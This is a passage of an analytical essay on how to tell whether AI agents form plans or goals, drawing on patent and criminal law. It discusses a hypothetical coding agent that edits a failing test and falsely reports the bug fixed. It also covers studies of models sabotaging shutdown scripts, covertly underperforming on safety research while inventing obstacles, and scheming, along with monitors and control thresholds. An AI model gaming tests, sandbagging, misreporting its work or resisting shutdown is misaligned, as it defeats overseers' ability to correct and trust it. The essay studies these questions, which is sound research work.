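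Only the intervention tests whether the early state affected the steps before the edit. A habit triggered by the sight of a failing test would give the agent no reason to start by looking somewhere else. The result is still modest, and replacing activations can create a plan as well as remove one. If this result also contributes a factor of three, the probability rises to 75%.

On these invented figures, the items considered together, as they would be under the rule of reason, make it more likely than not that the agent planned to change the test, but not that it had already planned to write 28. Having a third judge read the log would barely change the estimate. Deleting the suspected plan without replacing it would test the main remaining doubt about the intervention.

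## Can behaviour alone show a plan or a goal?

Behaviour can show that an agent has a goal if the agent keeps bringing about the same outcome when researchers change its circumstances. It can also make a plan likely if the agent takes early steps that help only with a later one. But behaviour can't show whether anything inside the agent represented the later step, or when it began to. People outside an AI company usually can't read or change its models' activations, so they often have only the models' behaviour and written reasoning as evidence.

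### Signs of a plan, and what else could explain them

The most direct sign of a plan is preparation. In the planned run, the coding agent opens the faulty function only to learn which wrong number the test will need. But agents open files and run code whatever they are about to do, so this step could also be routine. Researchers can check by making the step useless and seeing whether the agent still takes it. For example, the instruction could mention that the function currently returns 28. An agent that opened the function only to find that number should then skip the step.

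In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

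The fall from 100% to 17% shows that the detour depended on the door, and the remaining 17% roughly indicates how strong the habit of taking it is. But the model saw the whole grid before every move, so it could have followed a learned rule, such as going to the key whenever there is a door, without representing any later step. A better test would use a rule that training can't have taught, for instance that a blue stone opens the gate.

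Another sign is that the agent finds a new route when something blocks the first. If the test file is read-only, the agent might unlock it. But permission errors are common in programming, and training may have taught the agent to unlock any file that produces one. Researchers can check by also locking a file unrelated to the test. If the agent unlocks that one too, it probably has a habit of removing obstacles.

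Persistence can mislead in a similar way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had models stack blocks into a tower that collapsed at a certain height, and recorded whether they rebuilt it. In a related test, they counted how many times a model measured a block and found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which can look like persistence. Even real persistence is stronger evidence of a goal than of a plan, because an improvising agent with the same goal would also try again.

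An agent may also take extra steps now for a benefit later. Suppose the coding agent uses twenty commands to write a script that edits tests in bulk. It may have planned to edit many tests, or it may just tend to write scripts. Researchers can keep the extra steps the same and vary the later benefit. The script is worth writing if forty tests fail but not if one does, so an agent that looks ahead should write it only in the first case. Observers can also miss the benefit. The Sokoban player's circles looked like wasted moves until researchers decoded the route and found that it improved while the player circled.

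### Securing the outcome in advance

If an agent acts to bring about an outcome, it should lose its reason to act once that outcome is certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. In its simplest version, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been "just as good for the agent" had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

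In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended the payment. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some alternative,

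E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The last condition excludes side effects. The definition also fixes an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's choice matters. A recommender system that gains utility from viewing time does not intend the viewing of a user who has fallen asleep with the app running.

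Suppose the coding agent gains 10 points if the test passes and loses 1 point by making the edit. Editing gives it 9 points and stopping gives it 0. If the test were certain to pass anyway, stopping would give 10, so the agent would no longer make the edit. It therefore intends the test to pass. The edit also changes the file's modification date. If the date were certain to change anyway, stopping would still give 0 and the agent would still make the edit, so it does not intend to change the date.

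A real agent's utility can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version of their definition. Let M be the situation, M* the same situation with the outcome guaranteed, and Γ(M) the policy the agent adopts in M. The agent intends the outcome if Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M*), again for the smallest set of outcomes that makes a difference. They prove the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best available policy and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

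They applied this to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When those researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior, although it had collected the coin throughout training. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

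Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 by telling it to make the user say "banana." It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana," but kept trying when the user said "apple."

The definition gave the wrong result in a third example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until it saw the name "C-4", or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

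The coding agent poses the same problem. The simplest way to remove its reason for editing a test is to give it one that already passes, but this also removes the failure that would trigger a habitual edit, so the agent would leave the test alone in either case. Researchers should instead leave the test failing and remove the reason to fix it, for example by telling the agent that the project ignores the test's result. If the agent believes this and still edits the test, the edit is probably a habit.

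Even a clean result would not show when the agent decided. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future, and they define only the first. An agent that had planned from the start to edit the test would satisfy their definition, and so would one that decided to edit it after seeing it fail.

### Predicting an agent from its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number. They calculate how well an observer could predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, compared with guessing at random:

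MEG(π) = max over m of E[Σ (log m(D) − log 1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, each with n options. Each m is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. m(D) is the probability that the model gives to the choice the agent made. The score uses the m that best predicts the agent's choices, so an agent that pursues the goal poorly can still count as goal-directed.

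In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move an 80% probability, and its average log probability is −0.50. A coin toss would average −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The score is zero for random behavior and for any outcome the agent can't influence. It also falls when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then more likely to be an accident.

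In a longer version, the mouse smells the direction of the cheese before each of two moves and follows its nose both times. The goal of reaching the cheese predicts this behavior perfectly, whether the mouse worked out both moves at the start or improvised by choosing each one only when it was due. Successful prediction can therefore be evidence of a goal without showing that there was a plan.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the observer counts an agent's actions as outcomes, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed, because the observer can invent the goal of doing exactly those things. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative. A low score may only mean that the observer considered the wrong outcome. A goal that predicts behaviour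 well in one environment can also fail in another, as the goal of reaching the coin did in CoinRun.

### Ability, effort and mistaken beliefs

An agent can have a goal and be too weak to reach it. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare an agent's results with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result its abilities allow. If towers built at random averaged 15 cm, the model's towers 16 cm and the best towers within its abilities 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.5.

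To estimate R_c, they split a task into parts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings varied. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the full task.

Every model measured each block fewer times when it also had to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little. The newest model tested dates from February 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The method is still useful because it can distinguish a model's failure to use an ability from its lack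 of that ability.

Suppose the coding agent can fix the leap-year bug when that is its only task, but edits the test when asked to make the tests pass. It would score poorly on producing a correct function despite being able to write one. The score would not show whether the agent had planned the edit, made it out of habit, or read the instruction as permitting it. Everitt and colleagues measure directedness only toward the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may have given a model other goals, such as finishing quickly.

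An agent may also act on a mistaken view of its situation. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Someone who saw only the moves would have taken many of these errors as signs that the model had no goal.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves. Using activations from before the model reasoned, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This is an early sign that researchers can read an ordered series of actions from a language model, but the accuracy is low and guessing is a weak baseline. Changing activations one layer at a time did not affect the model's choice of action.

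### The dispute over evidence for scheming

Much of the behavioral evidence about planning comes from research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but researchers collected such examples without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

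Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the scheming literature, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

Some studies also lack controls. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, but they could have been bad moves. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the researchers told the models to underperform, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

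The critics also object to alarming cover stories. A model told to finish its work "at all costs" and also to shut itself down has contradictory instructions. Its behaviour might be similarly inconsistent if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, and nobody would find that threatening. The critics also object to describing models in mental terms, such as calling a model "willing" to do harm. They argue that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without sharing the gangster's desires.

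Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on several of the criticized papers, accepted much of this but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. He considered a study of how often models misbehave nearly worthless without controls, but thought one example may be enough to show what models can do, if the behavior is too sophisticated to be an accident. Researchers trying to break a rule that should always hold also need only one violation.

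He rejected the criticism of mentalistic language. He argued that if a model plays characters with beliefs and desires, it is appropriate to describe those characters in such terms, and that the character users nearly always meet is the default assistant.

Hubinger is right about single examples. If an agent edits a test against instructions, it has broken a rule whether or not it planned to. His defense of mentalistic language supports taking the intentional stance toward the assistant, which may help people predict what it will do. But the defense is not evidence that the assistant formed a plan before acting, and the word "scheming" implies that it did.

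#### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues sort such claims into three kinds. A behavioral claim is that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions. A functional claim is that the behavior has a consequence, such as leaving users with false beliefs. A causal-mechanistic claim identifies what produces the behavior, such as a training signal, part of the prompt or something inside the network. Each kind needs different evidence, and a study can support a narrow causal claim without showing any wider harm.

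The claim that the agent planned its edit is causal and mechanistic, because a plan has to shape the agent's steps. To support it, researchers need to intervene on the agent's circumstances or its activations and rule out other explanations.

Evidence from a probe is not automatically stronger than evidence from behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest text that resembled deception. In some examples, the user had asked for wrong answers as a game. In others, the model spoke as a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs or translated someone else's deceptive sentence. In several settings, the probes labelled between 87% and 100% of the honest examples as deceptive. They apparently responded to falsehood or role-play rather than to an intention to deceive. A probe for planned test edits should be checked in a similar way, on runs where the programmer asks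 the agent to explain why editing tests is bad practice.

One objection to such standards is that waiting for strong evidence could delay action against a catastrophe, as it did with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioral evidence can already justify monitoring and incident reporting, as long as nobody presents it as proof of intent. Others worry that researchers will add judges and prompts for show, slowing early work without changing its conclusions. That concern is reasonable when an effect is large and obvious, but researchers may need these checks to tell whether a small effect exists.

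### Do models resist being shut down?

The research group Palisade asked models to solve a series of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and continued. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time even when the prompt explicitly told them not to.

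*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, but that most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether these models' behaviour shows that they want to survive. They changed the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

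| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The measure counted a model as failing even if it only looked around the directory before complying, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

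The last two rows are the most informative. A model with a drive to survive should resist more when it faces replacement, and finishing its work should not make it willing to shut down. The last row also applies the test Ward and colleagues proposed, since the outcome is already secure when the shutdown request arrives. The resistance disappears, which suggests the models had been trying to finish the task.

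The two groups disagree less than it first appears. In their title, Schlatter and colleagues attribute the behaviour to incomplete tasks, and in the earlier *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade had already found that clearer instructions reduced it. Google DeepMind's team also found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own, and took this as a sign of how sensitive models are to wording. But Palisade's prompts did not eliminate the behaviour, even though Palisade told the model in one of them that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction." That sentence is hardly ambiguous, so if models still resist after reading it, ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

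A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is just what AI safety researchers have long feared. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on, and an explicit order may only outweigh that reason for now. One of the researchers replied that the model's reasoning about this particular task is enough to explain the results, without a general tendency toward self-preservation acquired in training. The researcher is right about what the data show, but an agent that disables its off switch is dangerous even if it does so only to finish its math problems.

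The experiment is weaker evidence about planning. In the version without advance warning, the model could only have planned its resistance to the shutdown after the message arrived, whereas the AZT draft showed the latest time by which a plan must have formed. After the message, the model might have planned a sequence of steps, such as finding the script, reading it and renaming it. It might equally have chosen each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Counting how often the model resisted can't distinguish these possibilities.

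### What a matched comparison can establish

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The study used the kind of control that critics of scheming research ask for, comparing matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, which makes it unlikely that the safety versions were just harder.

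If the tasks differed only in their framing, the framing caused the drop, which is good evidence of a disposition. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, so this training may have strengthened the disposition. It did not find the exact cause, but it did find that the drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI says refusing openly would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors.

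These results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra planned to underperform. It might have decided to when it read the task, then chosen an approach that would fail. Or it might have started normally and given up more easily whenever it met a difficulty. A learned reluctance around certain topics could also lower its score without any decision. OpenAI reported that its staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which is hard to explain as a lack of ability. But a model can abandon a solution without having planned to, and an average over many runs could include runs of all three kinds.

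Researchers could learn more by varying when they tell the model what the work is for. If they revealed the safety purpose halfway through, any difference in the first half would have to come from something else. They could also state the purpose at the start and withdraw it halfway. A model that had been reacting to each step should then recover, while one that had planned to fail might keep failing. The strongest evidence of a plan would be an early choice that helps only if the model fails later, such as picking a design that it rejects as unworkable when the same task has no safety framing.

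## Where does the comparison with patent law break down?

The comparison breaks down most seriously because courts assume that an inventor has a mind and ask only what was in it and when. With an AI system, people also dispute whether it had anything in mind at all. Investigators can account for most of the other differences by changing the test, but patent law doesn't help them determine why an agent acted as it did.

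### Courts presume that inventors have minds

Everyone in the AZT case assumed that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists could have ideas, and that assumption affects how much a document can prove. Jinek's notebook drawing of a guide RNA was good evidence of a thought because people who make such drawings nearly always understand them. A language model's sentence can be just as specific but is weaker evidence, because the model can produce it from many similar sentences in its training data.

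US patent law does not settle whether an AI system can have ideas. In 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container" and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. He said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either. The Patent Office refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and it uses the pronouns "himself" and "herself" but not "itself".

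The judges wrote that they did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters", and they left open whether an AI system can form beliefs. Thaler lost although the Patent Office had not challenged his account of how the inventions came about. Even perfect evidence that DABUS had formed a definite and complete idea would not have helped him. The court had earlier excluded corporations and governments as inventors too, so its rule is not evidence about how AI models work.

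The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas", but treats them as tools of the human who conceived the invention. It replaced guidance from February 2024 that had applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. The guidance does not bind judges. They had not yet ruled on its approach in November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

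Investigators can fix this problem by also requiring proof that the state exists. They don't have to decide whether a model is conscious or has beliefs, because a plan requires neither. Interventions have already shown that some models plan a coming noun or rhyme, but they haven't shown that a coding agent plans its decision to edit a test. An investigator of that edit therefore can't assume, as a court does, that the state exists.

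### Who has ordinary skill?

The person of ordinary skill, who sets the standard for a complete idea, has no obvious counterpart among AI systems. Researchers could instead ask whether the remaining steps would be routine for the model. They could write out the plan they decoded, such as "replace the expected value with whatever the function returns", and give it to 50 fresh copies of the agent. If nearly all of them finish without difficulty, the plan would count as complete.

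Almost everything is routine for a capable model. Copies of it told only to make the test pass would also finish, so a bare goal would count as a complete plan. Patent law avoids this problem by basing the standard on ordinary skill in the field. In the CRISPR case, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board assumed an ordinary scientist less capable than the laboratories that succeeded quickly. If the standard is instead the model's own skill, less detailed ideas will count as complete as models get stronger.

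It would be better to measure what the plan adds to the goal. Suppose copies given the decoded plan edit the test in 48 of 50 runs, while copies given only the goal edit it in 20 and repair the function in 30. The plan then determines a choice that the goal left open. If both groups edit the test 48 times, a habit the copies share may be supplying what the plan leaves out. Researchers could check by giving the plan to a model of similar ability from another developer. This makes the method usable, but it now measures how much a plan determines.

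The USPTO's guidance also repeats the rule that inventors who can't describe an invention with particularity can't prove that they had a complete picture of it. This rule is less reasonable for a model. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a wrong description of how it had done so. For a model, the description has to come from researchers, who can test it by intervening in the model.

### An agent that keeps changing its plan

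Patent law's requirement that an idea be permanent suits a coding agent as poorly as it suited the Sokoban network. Commands fail and files have unexpected contents, so a capable agent has to revise its plans.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, tested how an AI agent responds to repeated failure. They told it to build a web server with user authentication, then introduced problems such as missing software, denied permissions and a corrupted configuration. Across 50 trials, the agent often changed its approach, sometimes switching programming languages. It never replaced the assigned objective, even when it gave up. Gervais and Nay compare this behavior to the persistence from which courts infer purpose.

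Like other kinds of persistence, keeping to the objective is better evidence of a goal than of a plan. It is also not very surprising, because the objective came from the prompt, which an agent can normally consult throughout its work. An agent that switches languages halfway through had no permanent idea of the server by the standard of patent law, but it might have been planning all along. Permanence is therefore the wrong requirement for deciding whether an agent planned at all.

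A better test is whether the agent changes later steps before they are due. Suppose the coding agent learns at the start that the test file will become read-only after its tenth command. If it already plans to edit the test, it should make the edit earlier; otherwise, it should carry on as usual and may find the file locked. The notice might also prompt an edit the agent would not otherwise have made, but then the total number of edits should rise. If the agent makes about as many edits as before, only earlier, it was probably planning them.

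### Whose plan is it?

A patent must name a person as the inventor. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* describes *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, which the Federal Circuit decided in April 2026. A company had left an inventor off its patents and could not add the name, because the law requires notice to everyone concerned and nobody could find the inventor. The company lost the patents. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that the correction procedure "assumes conception happened and only needs to be found", whereas the records of an invention made with AI may show plenty of human activity without showing that any particular person conceived the invention.

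With AI agents, the work may also pass through several systems. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked only for a report, and each ScraperBot may have done only what CreatorBot told it.

A coding task could be divided in the same way. A coordinating agent could ask one sub-agent what the function returns and tell another to put that number in the test. Neither sub-agent would need to know the purpose of its work. The coordinator may have planned the edit, or it may be following a company prompt to change any failing test. A hundred copies of an agent could edit tests in a hundred unrelated projects without a common plan, because training could have left the same habit in all of them.

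Patent practice offers some help in judging whether a prompt already contains the plan. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody advises inventors to keep prompts specific enough to show that the AI only carried out their instructions. If an inventor used a vague prompt, such as a request for every possible therapy in a set of cancer data, they would need to show what they contributed later. By the same reasoning, a programmer who writes "make the test pass" leaves the planning to the agent, whereas "change the 29 to 28" already contains the programmer's plan.

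Researchers can locate a plan within a group of agents by intervening at each point where it might be. They can reword the company's prompt, delete a message between agents, alter the coordinator's activations or substitute a model with different training. If a change at one point affects the preparatory steps as well as the edit, the plan was probably there. There may be several such points, or none if nothing represented the edit until the last sub-agent made it. In that last case there was no plan, however organized the result looks. This method needs access to every part of the system, which investigators may not have if the agents belong to different companies.

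Evidence that an AI system formed a plan doesn't determine who should be held responsible for it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on the long history of nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom legal authorities could find and question. Rajagopalan argues that an AI agent reverses this arrangement, because it can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human responsible for it.

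### Researchers can run the agent again

An AI system is easier to inspect than a human mind. In the English case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, replies that people can look inside an algorithm, so whether it expected a certain result is an observable fact. That claim is too strong for language models, whose activations need interpretation. Ashton also acknowledges that some algorithms learn successful behavior without explicitly predicting the results of their actions.

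The greater advantage is that researchers can repeat the events. They can restore an agent's text and files to an earlier point, change one thing and let the agent continue. No court could send Jinek back to March 2012 without his idea to see whether his laboratory would still have run the October experiment.

Courts accept notebooks and emails as evidence of an inventor's idea because they can't observe the idea or repeat its history. When an investigator can rerun an AI agent, the standard of proof should be higher in one respect, because 50 reruns would provide stronger evidence than one sentence from the agent's log.

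Replay requires the same version of the model, the complete text of the original run and a copy of everything the agent could read or change. Investigators can't restore all of this if the agent has sent emails or dealt with other people. Repeated runs also show what the model tends to do, which may differ from what it did in the original run. Starting from the saved text reduces this problem, but each continuation is still a new run.

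### Who should have to prove what?

Inventors gain from being believed, so patent law makes them prove an early conception date, as Apator had to. When the evidence is inadequate, the court assumes there was no earlier conception, and if that assumption is wrong, an inventor loses a patent.

An AI system's overseer may have more to fear from missing a plan. Let p be the probability that there was a plan, C the cost of acting against an agent that had none, and L the cost of ignoring one that did. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and ignoring the agent has an expected cost of pL, so the overseer should act when

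p > C / (C + L)

Suppose we count a needless check by a programmer as a loss of 1 unit and a missed plan as a loss of 20. The overseer should then order a check whenever the probability of a plan is above 1/21, or just under 5%. Withdrawing the model and announcing that it schemes is a much more serious step. If doing this wrongly would be nine times as bad as missing a plan, the probability would have to be above 90%. The 75% estimate from the combined evidence in the test-editing case would justify the check but not the withdrawal and announcement.

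Even with a low threshold for investigating, some alarms aren't worth checking. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 runs contain a planned edit, and that a monitor flags nine of these and 5% of the rest. It will flag about 510 runs, and fewer than 2% of them will contain a planned edit. That is below even the 5% threshold for investigating, so the overseer needs a better monitor or a check that takes less work.

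The incentives also differ. A developer may benefit if investigators conclude that its agent had no plan, while a researcher may attract more attention by finding one. Neither should be able to settle the question with evidence that only they can explain. An overseer should be equally careful about unsupported denials and accusations.

Gervais and Nay suggest that when a company controls a system but can't explain its behavior, courts might draw an inference against the company or require less evidence from the people the system harmed. This is a reasonable way to decide who pays, especially if the company could have kept better records, but a company's inability to explain a network is hardly evidence of what the network represented.

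### Motive and premeditation

The conception test can support a finding that an agent had a plan, but not that it had a particular goal or a culpable intention. The AZT inventors' reasons for choosing the drug had no bearing on whether they had conceived the treatment. Similarly, an agent might plan to change 29 to 28 because it wrongly believes that 2024 was not a leap year or because it wants to hide a bug, and the two plans could be equally definite. Changing the test won't fix this limitation, because patent law has no need for a test of motive.

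In criminal law, it often matters whether someone planned an act before committing it. In *People v. Anderson* (1968), the California Supreme Court considered how prosecutors can prove premeditation, which can raise a murder in California from the second degree to the first. The court held that premeditation requires more reflection than forming an intention to kill. The killer must have acted on "a pre-existing reflection", so someone can kill intentionally without having planned to.

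The court sorted the evidence in earlier cases into planning activity, motive and manner of killing. It found that courts typically uphold a verdict of premeditated murder when all three are present. Otherwise, they require either extremely strong evidence of planning or evidence of motive together with evidence of planning or manner.

| Evidence | What it means in *Anderson* | In the coding agent | Why it could mislead |
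|---|---|---|---|
| Planning activity | Earlier conduct directed toward the killing | It runs the function only to learn which wrong number to put in the test | It may run every function it opens |
| Motive | A reason to kill that arises from the killer's relationship with the victim | Training rewarded it for passing tests | The same reward applies in every run, planned or not |
| Manner | A method so exact that it suggests a preconceived design | It changes one number and leaves the rest of the file alone | Models make exact edits routinely |

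The defendant in *Anderson* had killed a ten-year-old girl, inflicting more than 60 wounds. He had apparently tried to clean up the blood, and had lied to her family about it. The court found no evidence of any of the three kinds, held that brutality alone can't prove premeditation, and reduced the conviction to second-degree murder. It contrasted the case with *People v. Hillery*, in which the killer parked near the victim's house, entered secretly, cut a cord to tie her hands and took her to a place where others were unlikely to interrupt.

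The decision suggests that neither serious harm nor a later cover-up is evidence that an agent planned its action. If the coding agent falsely reports that the bug is gone, it may have decided to mislead the programmer only after making the edit.

Under *Anderson*, evidence of motive and manner together can be enough to show premeditation. That standard would be too lenient for AI agents, because a habit learned in training could produce both. For example, if an agent had learned to alter failing tests, its reward for passing them would look like a motive and its precise edit would look deliberate, even if it had planned nothing. Preparatory steps are better evidence of a plan, provided they are not just routine.

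The California Supreme Court held in another case that an intention and the act may be "as instantaneous as successive thoughts of the mind", as long as deliberation and premeditation come before the act. The California Court of Appeal (2016) repeated the rule that the extent of reflection matters more than its duration. That rule suits AI systems, which can do a great deal of computation in a second. The length of a chain of thought is also a poor measure of deliberation.

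### Proposals for judging intent in AI systems

Ashton adapts several categories from criminal law, including direct intent, which covers both an actor's goal and the means to it. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, an agent that edits a test to make it pass intends both the edit and the passing result.

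Oblique intent covers side effects that the actor knows are practically certain. Ashton's example is a person who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. Ward and colleagues' definition is narrower because it excludes side effects. If Bob knew that his garage fire was practically certain to destroy Alice's car, he obliquely intended the car's destruction.

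For the coding agent, oblique intent could include leaving the programmer with a broken function. Investigators would have to show that the agent foresaw this outcome, but not that it wanted it to happen. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds the category to two formal theories without requiring knowledge of the actor's utility function, which makes it easier to apply to real agents. But reading foresight such as "the bug will remain" from a network's activations is no easier than reading a plan from them.

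Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use observable features of AI systems as substitutes for mental states. Goal-directedness would stand in for intent, prediction for foresight, and safety features for the care the law expects. Courts would then place these features in a causal diagram to trace responsibility to developers, deployers and users. This could help show which people made which choices, but like other measures of goal-directedness, it doesn't establish planning.

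Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a numerical score. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C), then take the average:

FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) gives a system a score that places it on one of five levels, from 0 to 4, and higher levels call for stricter oversight. Level 3 starts at a score of 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. As an illustration, Chiappetta and Mahari give a system that drafts contracts a score of about 3.0 and suggest that a lawyer should then approve its key clauses.

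Foresight matters most for planning, but the average can hide its absence. A system with 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would score 3.2 and reach the second-highest level without anticipating any consequences. The score also describes a system in general, so it can't show whether the system planned a particular edit. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that a system might game it. One part, temporal commitment, could still help investigators because it measures whether a system keeps to its plan after an interruption. Researchers could interrupt the coding agent with an unrelated task, remove any written plan it could reread, and see whether it returns to the edit.

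Gervais and Nay prefer a list of factors to a score. They would consider how independently a system acts, how persistently it pursues an objective, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain and where its owners use it. Only the first two describe the system's conduct. The same chatbot could more easily count as acting intentionally if its users were children than if they were engineers. Gervais and Nay accept this because they regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. A finding of intent under their approach would therefore be poor evidence that the system had formed a plan.

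### Can the law do without an AI system's intentions?

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that present AI systems don't have intentions in the way that people do. If liability depended on intention, companies might escape it by having an AI system do what a person would otherwise have done.

They propose two familiar solutions. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intention and hold the people who design and use the program to a standard such as reasonable care. Under the second approach, if a language model invents a criminal record for someone, a court would ask whether the designers had taken reasonable steps to prevent such statements, as it would with a defective product, and not whether the model knew that the statement was false.

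Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of what a human defendant was thinking. In cases about online threats, the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to show that the speaker understood how threatening the words were, because fear of prosecution might otherwise discourage lawful speech. AI programs have no comparable liberty to protect, so a stricter standard would not harm them in this way.

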